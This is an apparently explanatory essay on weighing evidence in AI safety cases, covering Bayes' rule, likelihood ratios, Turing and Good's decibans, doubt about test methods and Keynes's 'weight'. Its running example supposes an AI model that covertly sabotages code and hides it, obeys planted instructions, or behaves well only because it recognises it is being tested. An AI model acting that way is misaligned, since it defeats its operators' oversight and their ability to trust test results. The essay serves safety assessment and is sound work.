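# Weighing a few strong results against many weak ones in AI safety cases

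## What a safety case is and how its evidence can be spread

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that people can use a system in a given way without unacceptable risk. Definitions vary little between fields. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that holds for one application in one environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective (what counts as safe enough), an argument that the system meets the objective, the evidence for that argument, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). A folder of test reports or a list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because neither explains why the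 system is safe enough. The burden of proof lies with the developer, whose argument has to persuade reviewers who start from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a firm could follow every rule without examining what might go wrong in its own plant. Safety cases developed as the alternative, and nuclear power and aviation now use them. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, and that critics say they give false assurance.

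OpenAI took up safety cases for training its most advanced models in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, still described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

### A small case

Suppose a company wants to let an AI model work on its internal software for six months. The model will have no internet access, and an engineer will review each change before it goes live. The top claim of the safety case is that the model is safe enough in this setting for these six months. "Safe enough" needs a number or at least a description. In their sketch of a safety case for a widely released model, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event that kills a thousand people or more.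 The company has less at stake and might accept a small chance of losing a week's work.

Nobody can test the top claim directly, so the company splits it into subclaims:

- The model will not covertly act against its operators, for instance by sabotaging code and hiding the fact.
- The model will not obey instructions that an outsider has planted in a file it reads.
- The engineers will catch the model's honest mistakes before these do damage.

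The top claim is the parent of these three subclaims, and each subclaim needs its own results. A result is the outcome of one test, study, proof or observation. For the first subclaim, the company has tests in which the model could have gained by deceiving its operators but did not deceive them. For the second, it has a report from a red team (a group whose job is to attack the system) that tried and failed to hijack the model. For the third, it has the records of earlier code reviews.

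The argument connects the layers of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the rule that takes a reader from the evidence or subclaims to the claim above. One such rule is "The red team failed, so outsiders will fail too." As AISI points out, a red team's failure deserves trust only if there is reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. A stated condition of this sort is called a sideclaim, and without it a reader can't distinguish a lazy red team's report from a good one's.

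A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a result or a step of the argument. The obvious defeater for the deception tests is that the model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This undermines the step from "the model behaved well in the tests" to "the model will behave well at work", without disputing that the model passed or showing that it is dangerous. Until the company answers this defeater, the passes are very weak evidence of how the model will behave at work. The company could start by measuring how often the model recognises a test, which OpenAI asks developers to do in its September guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

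Tests can also mislead when they leave out the situation that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access to the model.

In older engineering, a result could come closer to settling a subclaim. Engineers built an aircraft's control system to a specification, the same inputs gave the same outputs, and a proof or a complete set of tests left little doubt about how it would behave. Lee and colleagues argue that this does not hold for AI models. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and they often have no fixed standard of correct behaviour to test against, so safety arguments rely less on deduction and more on statistics. Nearly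 every result in an AI safety case therefore leaves some doubt.

### Subclaims that must all hold, and legs that stand alone

An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability she assigns to its being true, and her doubt is one minus that probability. How another item of evidence changes her confidence depends on how that item connects to the claim above it.

The company's top claim depends on all three subclaims. If the model obeys planted instructions, the case for the top claim fails, even if the model is otherwise honest. If the assessor is 90% confident in each subclaim and the subclaims are independent, her confidence that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With four such subclaims, it falls to about 66%, and with ten, to about 35%.

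*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends at its top level on four claims, all of which must hold. It concerns a model that developers train through debate, a method in which AI models argue against each other before a judge. The claims are that the model has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the model will not become much less honest once in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. If being good at the game did not imply honesty, for example, the model's skill would give no reassurance.

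A fourth subclaim is often an assumption that a three-part case also relies on but leaves unstated. Stating it lowers the overall confidence figure without adding any new doubt, so leaving it out does not make a case safer.

A leg, by contrast, is a line of argument that supports a claim without needing the other lines. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) call an argument "alternative" if it has separate legs and "complementary" if all its parts are required. Their example of an alternative argument supports the claim that a system is fit for use with both conclusive tests and formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. If someone discredits the tests, the proof still gives the claim some support. With 50% confidence in the tests, 75% in the verification, and no doubt that either would be enough,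 their formula gives 87.5% confidence in the claim, compared with 37.5% if the claim required both.

So an extra leg can raise confidence, whereas an extra requirement lowers it. The extra leg helps only to the extent that it would still hold if the others failed. If the engineers wrote the tests from the same specification that the proof relies on, and that specification is wrong, both legs fail together and 87.5% is far too high.

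The two arrangements are easy to confuse in a diagram because both appear as several boxes under one box. A quick way to tell them apart is to cross out an item and check the claim above it. The item was required if the claim loses its support, and belonged to one of several legs if the claim is only weakened.

### Safeguards reduce harm, results reduce doubt

People also use "layers" to mean safeguards. OpenAI, for example, says that if one layer of its protections fails, others help to prevent harm, limit the consequences or raise an alarm. The arithmetic of safeguards looks like that of legs, but safeguards change how often harm actually occurs. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of a thousand. A monitor stops nine in ten attempts, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) also stops nine in ten. If the two fail independently, harm occurs in one task out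 of a hundred thousand.

Passing a test gives an assessor more reason to believe a model is safe, but it doesn't change the model. A model disposed to deceive its operators is just as disposed to do so after passing ten tests. A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. In July, for example, OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations and add monitoring before it restored limited access.

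In practice, one tool can provide both kinds of layer. A monitor that blocks harmful actions is a safeguard, and its log of six months without an alert is a result, though it may be weak evidence if the monitor misses subtler attempts. The claim that the monitor stops nine attempts in ten also needs evidence. But running ten tests on a model does not add ten safeguards.

### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

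Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a result should change an assessor's beliefs.

The company's second subclaim is that the model will not obey planted instructions. Before any test, the assessor gives this subclaim a probability of 80%. She then runs a test, which the model passes. A model would pass this test 90% of the time if the subclaim were true of it, and 30% of the time if the subclaim were false.

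Out of a hundred models in the same position, the subclaim would be true of eighty, and 72 of those would pass. It would be false of the other twenty, and six of those would pass. The subclaim would therefore be true of 72 of the 78 models that pass, so her confidence should rise from 80% to about 92%.

Bayes' rule puts the same count into symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(claim | result) = P(result | claim) × P(claim) / P(result)

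Here that is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.78, where 0.78 is the overall probability that a model passes, whether or not it is sound.

The rule is simpler in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For the pass this is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. Then:

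odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Four times three gives 12 to 1, and odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 12/13, the same 92%.

The assessor needs more than the 90% pass rate for sound models, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of that rate to the pass rate for unsound models. If unsound models also passed 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave her confidence unchanged. A pass can raise her confidence only because a failure would have lowered it. Of the hundred imagined models, eight sound ones and fourteen unsound ones fail, so a failure would have cut her confidence to 36%.

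### One strong result or ten weak ones

The following sections return to an example about the company's first subclaim: the model will not covertly act against its operators in deployment. The assessor starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. This keeps the arithmetic easy, because when the starting odds are even, the odds after a result equal its likelihood ratio. The 50% is not an estimate of how trustworthy real models are.

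She can have one of two bodies of evidence. The first is a single strong result, such as a clean inspection of the model's internal workings, where the inspection always comes back clean if the claim is true and does so only once in a hundred times if it is false. The second is ten weak results, each from a test in which the model had an opportunity to deceive its operators and passed.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false |
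|---|---|---|
| The single strong result | 100% | 1% |
| Each of the ten weak results | 80% | 50% |

The percentages are invented, and the inspection is more reliable than anything a developer could order today.

Should the inspection or the ten tests reassure her more? Each test is weak compared with the inspection, since a model that would betray its operators passes it half the time. But if she later finds a mistake in one test, she still has the other nine, whereas a mistake in the inspection could leave her with nothing. It is also odd that the model passed all ten, because a model that deserved her trust would fail two on average. The table gives the rates for each test by itself, so it doesn't show whether a model that can fool one test can fool them all.

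## How strong a single result is, and how doubt about its method limits it

Given the percentages in the table, a clean inspection and ten passed tests should reassure the assessor almost equally. The inspection has a likelihood ratio of 100% / 1%, or 100. Each passed test has a ratio of 80% / 50%, or 1.6, and ten such ratios multiply to about 110. Since she started at even odds, the inspection raises her odds to 100 to 1, or 99.0% confidence, and the ten tests raise them to about 110 to 1, or 99.1%.

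Ten straight passes are unlikely from either kind of model, but only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the calculation. A trustworthy model passes all ten tests about 11% of the time, and a model that would betray its operators does so about 0.1% of the time, so the result is 110 times as likely from a trustworthy model. The assessor would have learned much less from a more typical record, such as eight passes and two failures. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 20% / 50%, or 0.4, so the combined ratio would be only 6.9, which would leave her 87% confident that the model is trustworthy.

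### Adding strengths

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good measures how strongly a result supports a claim by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, an assessor can add this number to the logarithm of her prior odds to get the logarithm of her new odds. Good learned the method from Alan Turing, who used it in 1941 to break German naval codes. Turing called the unit for base-10 logarithms a ban, and a tenth of it a deciban. The clean inspection provides 20 decibans of evidence. Each passed test provides about 2, and all ten together provide about 20.4.

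I. J. Good thought that a deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive. If he was right, each of the ten passes provides only twice that much evidence. A reader who takes the test reports one at a time could dismiss each of them without realising that together they provide as much evidence as the inspection.

His own example is a die that may be loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die as from a fair one, so each six adds 3 decibans to the claim that the die is loaded. Any other number is four-fifths as likely, so it subtracts about 1 deciban. Someone who throws the die many times only needs to keep a running total.

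The safety claim is less simple than the die example because a model can be untrustworthy in many ways. Some untrustworthy models would betray their operators at the first chance and others only for a large reward, and they would pass the tests at different rates. The 50% in the table is an average of these rates, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks each kind of model is. For this reason, Good reserves "likelihood ratio" for simple cases like the die and uses "Bayes factor" as the more general term. The arithmetic is the same, but the result depends partly on the assessor's judgement.

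Strengths add this way only under conditional independence, which means that once she knows whether the claim is true, learning one result must not change the probability she gives another. The probability that a trustworthy model passes two tests is then the first pass rate times the second, and the same holds for an untrustworthy model. Dividing the first product by the second gives the first test's ratio times the second test's ratio. If independence fails for either kind of model, the ratios no longer multiply. An untrustworthy model that passes one test may well be more likely than the average untrustworthy model to pass the next, and in that case 110 is too high.

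*The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) gives the rule for combining dependent results. The strength of two results together is the strength of the first plus the strength the second still has once the first is known. If the second is a copy of the first, it adds nothing. Good applies this to juries, who should not count the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence against him, because the evidence in the trial overlaps with the reasons for putting him on trial.

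Even when weak results are independent, their total can point the wrong way. Good calls a theorem of Turing's about this perhaps the most terrifying in mathematics. When the total of many small strengths is roughly normally distributed, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Ten tests of a trustworthy model yield about 8 decibans in its favour on average, with a standard deviation nearly as large. A direct count of the possible outcomes shows that the total counts against a trustworthy model about 12% of the time, when it passes six tests or fewer, and in favour of an untrustworthy one about 17% of the time, when it passes seven or more.

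### High confidence from weak evidence

Neither our confidence after seeing a result nor the rise in that confidence is a good measure of the result's strength. Good points out that increases from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 100% are the same size. The first needs a likelihood ratio of 3, but no finite ratio is enough for the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, with a probability attached to each. An assessor wants to know whether a piece of software is correct. She is 99% confident that its specification is right. If it is, she gives the software a 99% chance of being correct, and if it is wrong, 50%. She is therefore 98.5% confident that the software is correct before anyone tests it.

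The tests depend on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output counts as right. Engineers derive the oracle from the specification, so if the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too. The assessor considers the oracle 95% likely to be sound if the specification is right and 2% likely if the specification is wrong.

When the software passes the test, an assessor's confidence rises to 99.49%, but she had nearly all of that confidence beforehand. In Bloomfield and Rushby's results, a correct system passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 3, or less than 5 decibans. An assessor who started at 50% would have finished at 75%.

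A pass on this test is weak evidence, but a failure would have been strong evidence, because an incorrect system is about 46 times as likely to fail as a correct one. A failure would still have left her 59% confident that the software was correct, again because she started so high. Someone who read only the final confidence figures might therefore wrongly conclude that the test can't tell her much either way.

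Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check on whether the specification is testable, and allow testing only if the check goes well. The pass rate of incorrect systems drops from 33.07% to 13.33%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from about 3 to about 7.5. Final confidence rises from 99.49% to 99.85%, which looks hardly worthwhile unless the assessor also considers the likelihood ratio.

The 33% doesn't fit Bloomfield and Rushby's own table. There, an incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a sound oracle and 30% of the time with an unsound one, and no weighted average of the two can exceed 30%. Either the table or the calculation contains a mistake. The printed inputs give about 14%, a likelihood ratio of about 7, and a final confidence of 99.8%. The 13.33% is probably too high as well. Bloomfield and Rushby call their inputs "plucked from the air", so the exact values matter little.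 Their conclusion still holds after the correction, because a ratio of 7 raises an assessor's confidence from 50% to only 87%, and the rest still comes from the prior.

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier paper, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), gives a non-numerical example. A team argues that its oracle is sound because it performed well on the previous version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether that record can distinguish a sound oracle from an unsound one now. If the requirements have changed, it can't, because the team would have the same record whether or not the oracle is sound for the new requirements. The same question applies when a company reuses last year's red-team report for this year's model.

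### Where 4,602 tests come from

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. By a standard figure that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an assessor can be 99% confident in this claim after 4,602 demands without a failure.

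The figure follows from Bayes' rule and a uniform prior on *p*, the unknown probability of failure on one demand. A uniform prior means that, before testing, the assessor considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely.

1. A system with failure probability *p* survives *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Bayes' rule weights each value of *p* by how well it predicted the result. After *n* clean demands, her belief is spread over the values of *p* in proportion to (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
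3. The total area under that curve is 1/(*n* + 1). The area to the right of *p* = 0.001, where the claim is false, is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1).
4. Her remaining doubt is the second area divided by the first, which is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹.
5. For this to be no more than 1%, *n* + 1 must be at least log 0.01 / log 0.999, or 4,602.9. Since *n* is a whole number, she needs 4,602 clean demands.

A claim ten times as demanding needs about ten times as many tests, so one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million.

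The uniform prior gives the claim a probability of only 0.1% and gives a 50% chance that the system fails more often than it works, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The 4,602 passes have to move her odds from 999 to 1 against the claim to 99 to 1 in favour, a likelihood ratio of about 99,000. If she instead starts at 50% and spreads the other half of her belief evenly over the failure rates above one in a thousand, 94 passes are enough for 99%, because most of the bad systems she considers possible would have failed by then. If she starts at 50% but puts the other half on a failure rate of 1.1 in a thousand, she needs about 5,800. Quoting the number of tests without the prior therefore leaves out much of the reasoning.

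Bishop and colleagues note that the calculation also assumes that the oracle reports a failure if and only if there was one, and that the testers choose each demand with the same probability as it has in real use. The formula also assumes that *p* is the same on every demand and that no demand affects the next.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software rarely satisfies these conditions. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because the counter overflows. Another mishandles 29 February. If an operator starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. They add that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free operation unless somebody can justify carrying over the old results.

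The derivation is still valid, but its assumptions failed in both examples. The overflow breaks the assumption that *p* stays constant, and the leap-year fault went unseen because the test period left out a day that real use includes. An assumption can therefore be false while every test passes, so the 99% holds only for someone who is certain of the assumptions. Bishop and colleagues accept this and say that the effect of such doubt on confidence is hard to quantify. Relaxing the conditions slightly and claiming slightly less does not solve this problem, according to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on testing. Software has many sharp choice points, and a small change in how people use it can cause a large change in what it does.

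### When the test might pass anything

The running example assumes that the inspection works. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that it is broken and passes every model, perhaps because the software reads the wrong part of the model. A trustworthy model still passes for certain. An untrustworthy model can now pass either because the inspection is broken (5%) or because it works but makes its one-in-a-hundred mistake (95% × 1%), which gives a total chance of 5.95%.

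The likelihood ratio is then 100% / 5.95%, or about 17, and her confidence in the model after a clean inspection falls from 99.0% to 94.4%. If she later learned that the model had been untrustworthy, there would be an 84% chance that the inspection was broken and a 16% chance that it worked properly but made a mistake.

Rerunning the inspection hardly helps. A working inspection makes independent mistakes on each run, so an untrustworthy model gets through twice only once in ten thousand times, but a broken inspection lets it through every time. However many clean runs she collects, an untrustworthy model has at least a 5% chance of producing them all, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20. Two clean runs bring it to 19.96. An inspection that, when working, missed an untrustworthy model only once in a million times, but had the same 5% chance of being broken, would also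 give a ratio just under 20.

| Chance that the inspection passes any model | Ratio of one clean inspection | Confidence, starting from 50% | Ceiling on the ratio, however many reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99.0% | none |
| 1% | 50 | 98.0% | 100 |
| 5% | 17 | 94.4% | 20 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 90.2% | 10 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 82.8% | 5 |

The same doubt weakens the ten tests less if each test independently has a 5% chance of passing anything. The ratio of a single pass falls from 1.6 to 1.54, and ten passes multiply to about 76, or 98.7% confidence. The two bodies of evidence were equally strong before she considered their methods, but now the tests are much stronger. If one fault could spoil all ten tests at once, however, their combined ratio has an upper limit too.

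### Catastrophes with a probability of one in a billion

The effect is much larger when the claimed risk is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report which concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. They argue that a reader should not adopt this figure. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the argument in the report is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

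P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the total probability, which is far more than the report's own figure contributes. The reader's probability should be about a thousand times that figure, even though she thinks the report is very probably right.

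To estimate how often arguments fail, "Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, 20 to 40 million years, rested on a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction of one kind of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

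Estimates of how often expert work contains errors are rough. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription. Few of these errors would overturn a conclusion, and risk analysts may be more careful than busy hospital staff. Still, none of these figures makes a flaw rate of one in a billion believable.

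Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet, and put the probability below two in a billion per year. The analysis has around thirty steps. If each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

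The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived billions of years of bombardment by natural cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's own survival is poor evidence, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Ord and colleagues reasonably count this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. But the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom also repaired the argument, and their new bound, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original.

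The weak point in this reasoning is that it depends on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. In their opening example they chose one in a thousand. Had they chosen one in a million, the total would have been two in a billion, double the figure in the report. They have a good reply for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would tolerate a thousand expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, then P(X | not A) must be below 0.15% for running it to be acceptable. Anyone who claims it is that low needs a second argument to show it.

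So the formula shows which claim lacks support, though it doesn't yield a corrected probability. Physicists have sometimes ignored doubt about their method altogether. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write CERN's analysis of black holes, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify the last thirty or so zeros in that number.

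AI developers may soon have to defend numbers that are less extreme but still small enough to raise the same difficulty. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the yearly limit on the probability of catastrophe is one in ten million. If the argument for meeting that limit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in ten thousand, and developers have to explain why it is in the safety case.

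### A bound for failure rates

Bishop and colleagues reach a similar result by asking what the worst case could be, given what an expert has said. They had met engineers who reasoned, "I am 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, so I can safely treat one in a thousand as certain." The engineers hoped that the weaker claim would make up for their remaining 1% of doubt.

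Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the expert's doubt that the true rate is that low. The expert has said nothing about how the rest of her belief is distributed, so Bishop and colleagues take the worst distribution that fits her words. With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true, and the failure rate is at most *y*. With probability *x* the claim is false, and for all she has said the system could fail every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most:

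*y* × (1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For the engineers' claim, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.00001. The bound is just over 0.01, or one in a hundred, which is ten times the figure they wanted to treat as certain. Almost all of the bound comes from the doubt, so lowering the claimed rate to one in a billion would barely change it. To justify a bound of one in a thousand, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident in a rate of one in ten thousand.

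In terms of the collider formula, *x* is the chance that the argument is flawed, and Bishop and colleagues set the probability of disaster given a flaw to 1. This is very pessimistic, and they say the bound is too conservative for practical use until there is some operating experience. They then show that little experience is needed. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the bound is about 0.0105. After only 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.00057, close to the original claim. It falls quickly because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand, so testing rules out the worst possibilities first.

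Failure-free demands alone, however many, can't take the bound below the failure rate that the expert first named, because her stated belief doesn't distinguish a system that fails at exactly that rate from a much better one. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting her give some probability to the system being perfect. Enough failure-free demands will then bring the bound as low as she likes. She might give perfection some probability if, for example, the program is very simple and has a formal proof.

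Experts faced this problem in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The design required protection software to fail no more than once in ten thousand demands, and the experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in a thousand demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler backup system. Relying more on the backup worked better than arguing further about the original figure. The regulators accepted the weaker figure for the software, and later tests under realistic conditions supported it.

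The rapid improvement after 50 demands applies only if the oracle is perfect and the demands are representative. Both conditions are in dispute in the running example, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in deployment.

### Whether this doubt proves too much

A developer might complain that no evidence could satisfy such an assessor, who can always say that a test might be broken, and that the test used to check it might be broken too. Ord and colleagues discuss several versions of this complaint, including that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so disaster seems just as likely from not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for the pencil but is less useful for an AI model with access to a company's software,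 because the model has an obvious way to commit sabotage, and withholding it would not cause sabotage.

Another objection is that the paper itself may be mistaken. Ord and colleagues agree, and suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the reader's probability is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the report's figure.

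The complaint that an inspection might be broken is most forceful when the doubt isn't quantified. It applies to every inspection, so an assessor who can stop there can reject anything. Once she has to estimate the probability, the doubt often turns out to be harmless. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the inspection passes any model, the likelihood ratio of a clean result falls from 100 to 91, and her confidence falls from 99.0% to 98.9%. Doubt about a method matters when it is at least as large as the method's claimed error rate. A one-in-a-thousand doubt therefore undermines a claimed error rate of one in a billion but barely affects one of one in a hundred. A developer who asks the assessor for less confidence also has less to prove about the method.

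The assessor can reduce this doubt, though not by more of the same testing. The most direct way is to try the inspection on a model it should catch. Suppose she divides her 5% doubt into a 3% chance that the inspection passes everything and a 2% chance that it catches crude deception but misses the kind this model would use. The developer trains a model to deceive crudely, and the inspection flags it. This rules out the 3% possibility, because an inspection that passes everything would have passed this model too. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on the real model rises from 17 to about 33, and her confidence rises from 94.4% to 97.1%. The other 2% remains until the developer can test the inspection on a deceptive model that resembles the one she is worried about, which is harder to produce.

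Ord and colleagues recommend the same sort of checks for scientific arguments. If a theory of rare disasters also predicts how often small disasters occur, people can compare that prediction with the record. Independent researchers can redo the calculations, which catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong theory. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to show the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other.

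A separate argument for the same conclusion can help even when nobody finds out whether the first was sound. Ord and colleagues praise the way Giddings and Mangano structured their black-hole analysis. Giddings and Mangano first argue that any black hole made at CERN would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that lodged in the Earth. If that is wrong too, either the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would have made others that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the earlier ones fail, which repeating the first argument could not do.

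## How much evidence a probability rests on

If the assessor takes the methods on trust, she would be about 99% confident in the model after either the clean inspection or the ten passed tests, even though the inspection is only one result and the tests are ten. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this difference matters.

### Beans, urns and a penny

In an 1878 article, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagines a large bag of black and white beans. Someone takes a bean at random and hides it under a thimble. To judge its colour, an observer draws other beans one at a time, looks at each and puts it back. If she draws one white bean and one black, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems about even. After a thousand draws, half of them white, it still seems about even, but she has much better grounds for betting at those odds. Peirce concludes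 that expressing a state of belief takes two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. He concedes in a footnote that even two are not strictly enough, because the second number is also uncertain and would need a third, and so on without end.

Peirce also uses the beans to argue against adding up evidence. Twenty draws, all black, are a good reason to think that the hidden bean is black. After 2,000 draws, 1,010 black and 990 white, black is still ahead by twenty beans, but the chance that the hidden bean is black is close to even. If each black bean counted as one point for the claim and each white bean as one point against it, the two records would support it equally.

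He is right about the beans, but the addition fails here because each draw also gives information about the mixture in the bag, so the draws are not conditionally independent. With a uniform prior on the share of black beans, Bayes' rule gives 95.5% after the twenty draws and 50.5% after the 2,000.

The economist John Maynard Keynes named Peirce's second number "weight". Good's "weight of evidence" is a different quantity, the strength of a result. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 treatise on probability, Keynes says that new relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability but always increases the weight. He compares probability to the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight to their sum. A failed test therefore increases the weight just as a pass does, and a claim and its denial always have the same weight.

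In one of his examples, an observer has two urns of black and white balls. She knows that the first holds equal numbers of each and knows nothing about the proportions in the second. She gives a probability of one half to drawing a white ball from either urn, but her probability for the first urn rests on more evidence.

Keynes denies that an argument of greater weight is more likely to be right. Suppose half of a safety file makes a claim 80% probable and the whole file makes it 60% probable. The second figure has more weight, but both are correct for the evidence they rest on. Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice, though he returned to it later. As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts, a footnote in his *General Theory* distinguishes "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

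He also thought that people can only sometimes compare two amounts of evidence. They clearly can when both bear on the same claim and one contains all of the other plus something relevant. Ten passed tests are therefore more evidence than nine of those ten. But this rule doesn't apply to the running example, because neither the ten tests nor the inspection contains the other.

In 1958 the philosopher of science Karl Popper objected to subjective probability with what he called the paradox of ideal evidence. He asked how probable it is that the next toss of a certain penny will land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the penny would answer one half, and so would someone with a report of a million tosses, of which 500,000, give or take 20, landed heads. Popper found it startling that, if probability measures how rational it is to believe something, the report makes no difference to the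 belief. Defenders of subjective probability could add a second measure, of the amount of evidence, but he thought this would give up their basic assumption that rational belief varies along one scale, as temperature does.

### What a million tosses change

Stigler (2024) replies in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* that Popper looked only at an average. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the penny spreads her belief over every chance of heads from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. After the million tosses, the average is the same, but nearly all her belief lies very close to one half.

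The statistician Jimmie Savage had explained the difference to Popper without mathematics, in a letter of March 1958 that Stigler quotes. The report on the penny changes the probability of two heads in a row. That probability is a quarter for someone who has read the report, but it should be higher for someone who knows nothing about the penny, because a head on the first toss would be some evidence that the penny favours heads. With a uniform prior it is a third. Savage added that anyone who starts by giving two heads a probability of a quarter, three heads an eighth, and so on has opinions that no evidence will change. Popper replied about a week later but did not address the point, and he reprinted the paradox almost unchanged in 1959.

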